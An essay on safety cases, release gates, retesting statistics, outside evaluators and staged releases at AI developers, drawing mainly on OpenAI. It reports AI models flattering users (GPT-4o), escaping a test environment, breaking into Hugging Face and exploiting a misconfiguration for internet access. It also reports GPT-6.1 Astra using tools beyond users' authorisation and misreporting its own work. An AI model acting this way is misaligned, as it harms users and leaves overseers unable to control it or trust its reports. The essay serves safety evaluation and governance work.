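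They also criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

One reply is that the definition was never this narrow, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that such work discusses the earlier stages, but find the discussion too brief.

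AI developers can't yet argue from a system's design that it is safe, as aircraft engineers do, because no known formula links training decisions to the rate of catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) concedes that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. AI safety cases therefore rely heavily on tests, but that is no reason to start them late. A developer doesn't need a formula to list the hazards before training, or to record which designs it rejected and why.

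Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's worry still applies to any team that must argue for its own model, and the usual protection is to have someone else argue against it.

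### Who prepares, challenges and signs

OpenAI's September guidelines divide these jobs for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers or actions that score well. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent report once the safety case is complete. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company considers this in performance reviews.

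Giving several reviewers a veto helps only if they can notice different things. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw and they work independently, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If they read the same summary and the summary omits the flaw, all three miss it every time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that people at one level of management don't hold them all.

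In November, OpenAI added that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording doesn't specify which decisions they will see. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes similar arrangements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind's internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

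### What outside assessors can see

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with the access of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examines in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. They will check whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
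- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

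The right to report refusals is valuable because it lets readers tell missing evidence from a clean result. But thezvi argues the agreements fall far short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to some employees, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality.

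A more basic gap is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An auditor checking the example developer's decision would need the criteria with proof of when they were written, a log of every test including abandoned ones, a random sample of the graded answers, and a private conversation with the dissenter. Most of this doesn't require access to the weights.

### Retesting after a failure

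When a candidate fails a safety test, the developer usually changes something and tests again. Each attempt gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

That figure is for candidates exactly at the limit. Under a plan that allows no failures, a candidate at twice the limit passes 0.25% of the time, and ten such candidates have a 2.5% chance of producing at least one false pass. Retesting is therefore most likely to produce a false pass for models slightly over the limit, which are also the ones developers are most tempted to retest.

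When a repaired model passes a safety test, how far to trust the result depends on how likely the repair was to work. Suppose a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the developer understood the fault and the repair had a 70% chance of working, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the developer merely retrained with a different random seed, which had a 2% chance of fixing the fault, a model that passes the same test has a 73% chance of being unsafe.

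Training on the gate's own questions makes this worse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 1,000 fixed questions, and the developer trains it to answer those ten safely, then repeats the test. The model now passes, and the zero-failure bound appears to rule out any harm rate above 0.3%. But if the training taught the model little beyond those ten questions, its harm rate on new ones might still be 0.9%, and it would pass a test of 1,000 fresh questions only about once in 8,500 attempts. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the gate's questions causes a milder form of the same error, even if no one trains on them.

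The main remedy is to use fresh questions for every attempt. Chatrath and colleagues choose an oversight rule on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on cases not used to choose it. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep the test questions under controlled access. The developer still has to see some failures to fix them. Once its staff have read a question in the gate's test set, the developer should move that question to the training team's set and replace it with a new one.

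The developer should also decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, and make each test strict enough that the total chance of a false pass across all attempts stays within the permitted 5%. For dangerous doses, with a grader that misses nothing, a single attempt requires about 1.1 million clean answers. With three attempts, each requires about 1.5 million, and with ten, about 1.9 million. If the developer doesn't want to fix the number of attempts, it can permit a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first and halve that chance for each later one. The total then stays below 5% however many attempts it makes, and each attempt requires about 253,000 more clean answers than the last.

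Before a retest, the developer should write down the cause of the failure, the repair it made, and which results should improve. For example, if it traced dangerous doses to confusion between adults' and children's medicines, errors of that kind should fall sharply. If total errors fall but those remain, the repair didn't work as intended and the candidate may have passed by luck. After the last permitted attempt, the developer should reject the candidate or start again from an earlier checkpoint.

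### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

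The update had done well on most of OpenAI's tests of ability and behaviour and in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

The good A/B test result gave no reason to think the update was sound. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a sycophantic model was at least as likely as a sound one to produce that result (a likelihood ratio of 1 or higher). The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only result that pointed to the fault.

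OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make its model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Developers who test changes one at a time therefore also need to test them together.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is a qualitative judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to try some updates with volunteers first.

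### A training run on hold

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra, still in development, could carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended. It started that run on 28 August.

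This decision was made before training rather than just before release, which is what Feakins and colleagues ask for. It also delayed research. But the August post lists kinds of evidence without specifying what result would be enough, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether the evidence justified starting ten days later. The September guidelines would partly address this by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

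OpenAI was more precise about when to stop. If its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, even if nobody has confirmed a violation. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

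OpenAI had to stop again in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so the safeguards had evidently left some gaps when training resumed.

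OpenAI's later proposal for shared capability thresholds is no more specific about what evidence would be enough. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the company does not specify the threshold or how to pass it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

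On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

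The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit reports that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. This may be connected to the failure, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its limits. A developer that averaged the scores might have released it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had let good results outweigh a warning about behaviour. This time it let the failure outweigh the good results, helped by tests that measured the behaviour directly.

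OpenAI published neither the rates nor the limit, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. So the decision is closer to repairing and retesting the model than to rejecting it, and the next version will need fresh tests of scope and honesty. If OpenAI trains against the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, better scores on them will be weak evidence that the model has improved.

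### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with a small share of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the example model gives one harmful answer in 10,000, the developer detects half of them, and withdrawing the model takes a day, about as long as the GPT-4o rollback took. At full traffic, the developer detects a harmful answer within about half an hour, but the model gives another 100 during the withdrawal. With 1% of the traffic, detection takes about two days, and the model gives only one more during the withdrawal. The model gives about two harmful answers before detection in both cases, so starting small reduces only the harm done during the withdrawal. A developer that can withdraw a model within minutes therefore gains much less from it.

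If the developer detects no harmful answers for six days at any stage, it can be 95% confident that the model gives no more than about one a day at that level of traffic. Expanding the traffic tenfold could bring up to ten a day, so the developer should expand only if it could tolerate that many.

Who gets access to a model first also matters. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners. These partners are less likely than the public to misuse a model, so their use of it is a poor guide to how the public will use it. Releasing the model to a random 1% of ordinary users gives a better estimate of the harm rate.

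OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release that worked. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole tasks before restoring limited access.

David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, argues that this approach is no longer enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that AI companies need the layers of redundancy found in nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI responds that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's argument is strongest for harms that nobody can undo. Learning from failures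 is reasonable when a failure means an overconfident answer or a deleted file, but not when the first failure could be a large cyberattack, and it isn't an option for published weights.

To withdraw a model quickly, the developer should keep the previous version ready to run and practise switching back to it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the harm and began the full rollback the next day. Withdrawal should also cover whatever the model has influenced. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under the September guidelines, a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading answers.

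### When to reopen a decision

A decision is sound only while its assumptions remain true, so the developer should list in advance the events that would reopen it. For the running example, the list might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Two confirmed dangerous doses in one month | Stop answering dose questions and repeat the test |
| More than 1 million queries a day | Recalculate the limit |
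| A change to the weights, instructions, tools or filters | Decide whether the earlier result still applies |
| A better way to draw out dangerous abilities | Repeat the capability tests |
| A kind of harm that the grader misses | Grade a stored random sample of answers again |
| Six months without a review | Review the whole safety case |

The first trigger is based on the limit of one dangerous dose a year. A model exactly at that limit has an 8% chance of giving at least one dangerous dose in a given month, but only a 0.3% chance of giving two or more. One case should therefore lead to an investigation, and two in the same month are strong evidence that the model is over the limit.

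New results can reopen a decision before any harm occurs. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgement. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI decided to expand its testing and security before any release, and to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The company also told the US government about the delay.

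### What to write down

Other people can check a result only if the developer records how it was produced. This is a minimum record for the dose test in the running example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One answer to one question about doses |
| Numerator | 0 confirmed dangerous doses |
| Denominator | 1,250,000 answers, each to a different question |
| Grader | A language model that catches at least 90% of known dangerous doses; people checked every flag |
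| Conditions | Final weights, the system prompt and filters in use at release, questions drawn at random from last month's traffic |
| Bound | 2.66 in a million at 95% confidence, against a limit of 2.74 |

Leaving a field out of the record can change the conclusion. Without the grader's sensitivity, a reader would calculate a bound of 2.40 in a million. If the developer had stopped at 1.1 million answers, that calculation would have given 2.72, which meets the limit, but allowing for the answers the grader missed would have given 3.03, which exceeds it. The record should also give the number of earlier attempts, who signed, the dissent and the response to it, and the events that would reopen the decision.

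Companies rarely publish even the two counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measured harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents reported how closely the trials resembled each other, so readers can't judge how much independent evidence there was. Kaur proposes that developers publish a fuller version of this record for each kind of harm, and publicly register their criteria and sampling method before deciding whether to deploy.

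### What the law requires

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers two sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. Both require testing and reporting, but neither amounts to a full independent audit of a release decision.

The Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' part in it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require them to hire an independent auditor.

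Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

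OpenAI applies its legal risk process to models it has released. It applies the process to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they bypass human oversight. A decision to continue a training run, such as the one in August 2026, may therefore be largely outside that process.
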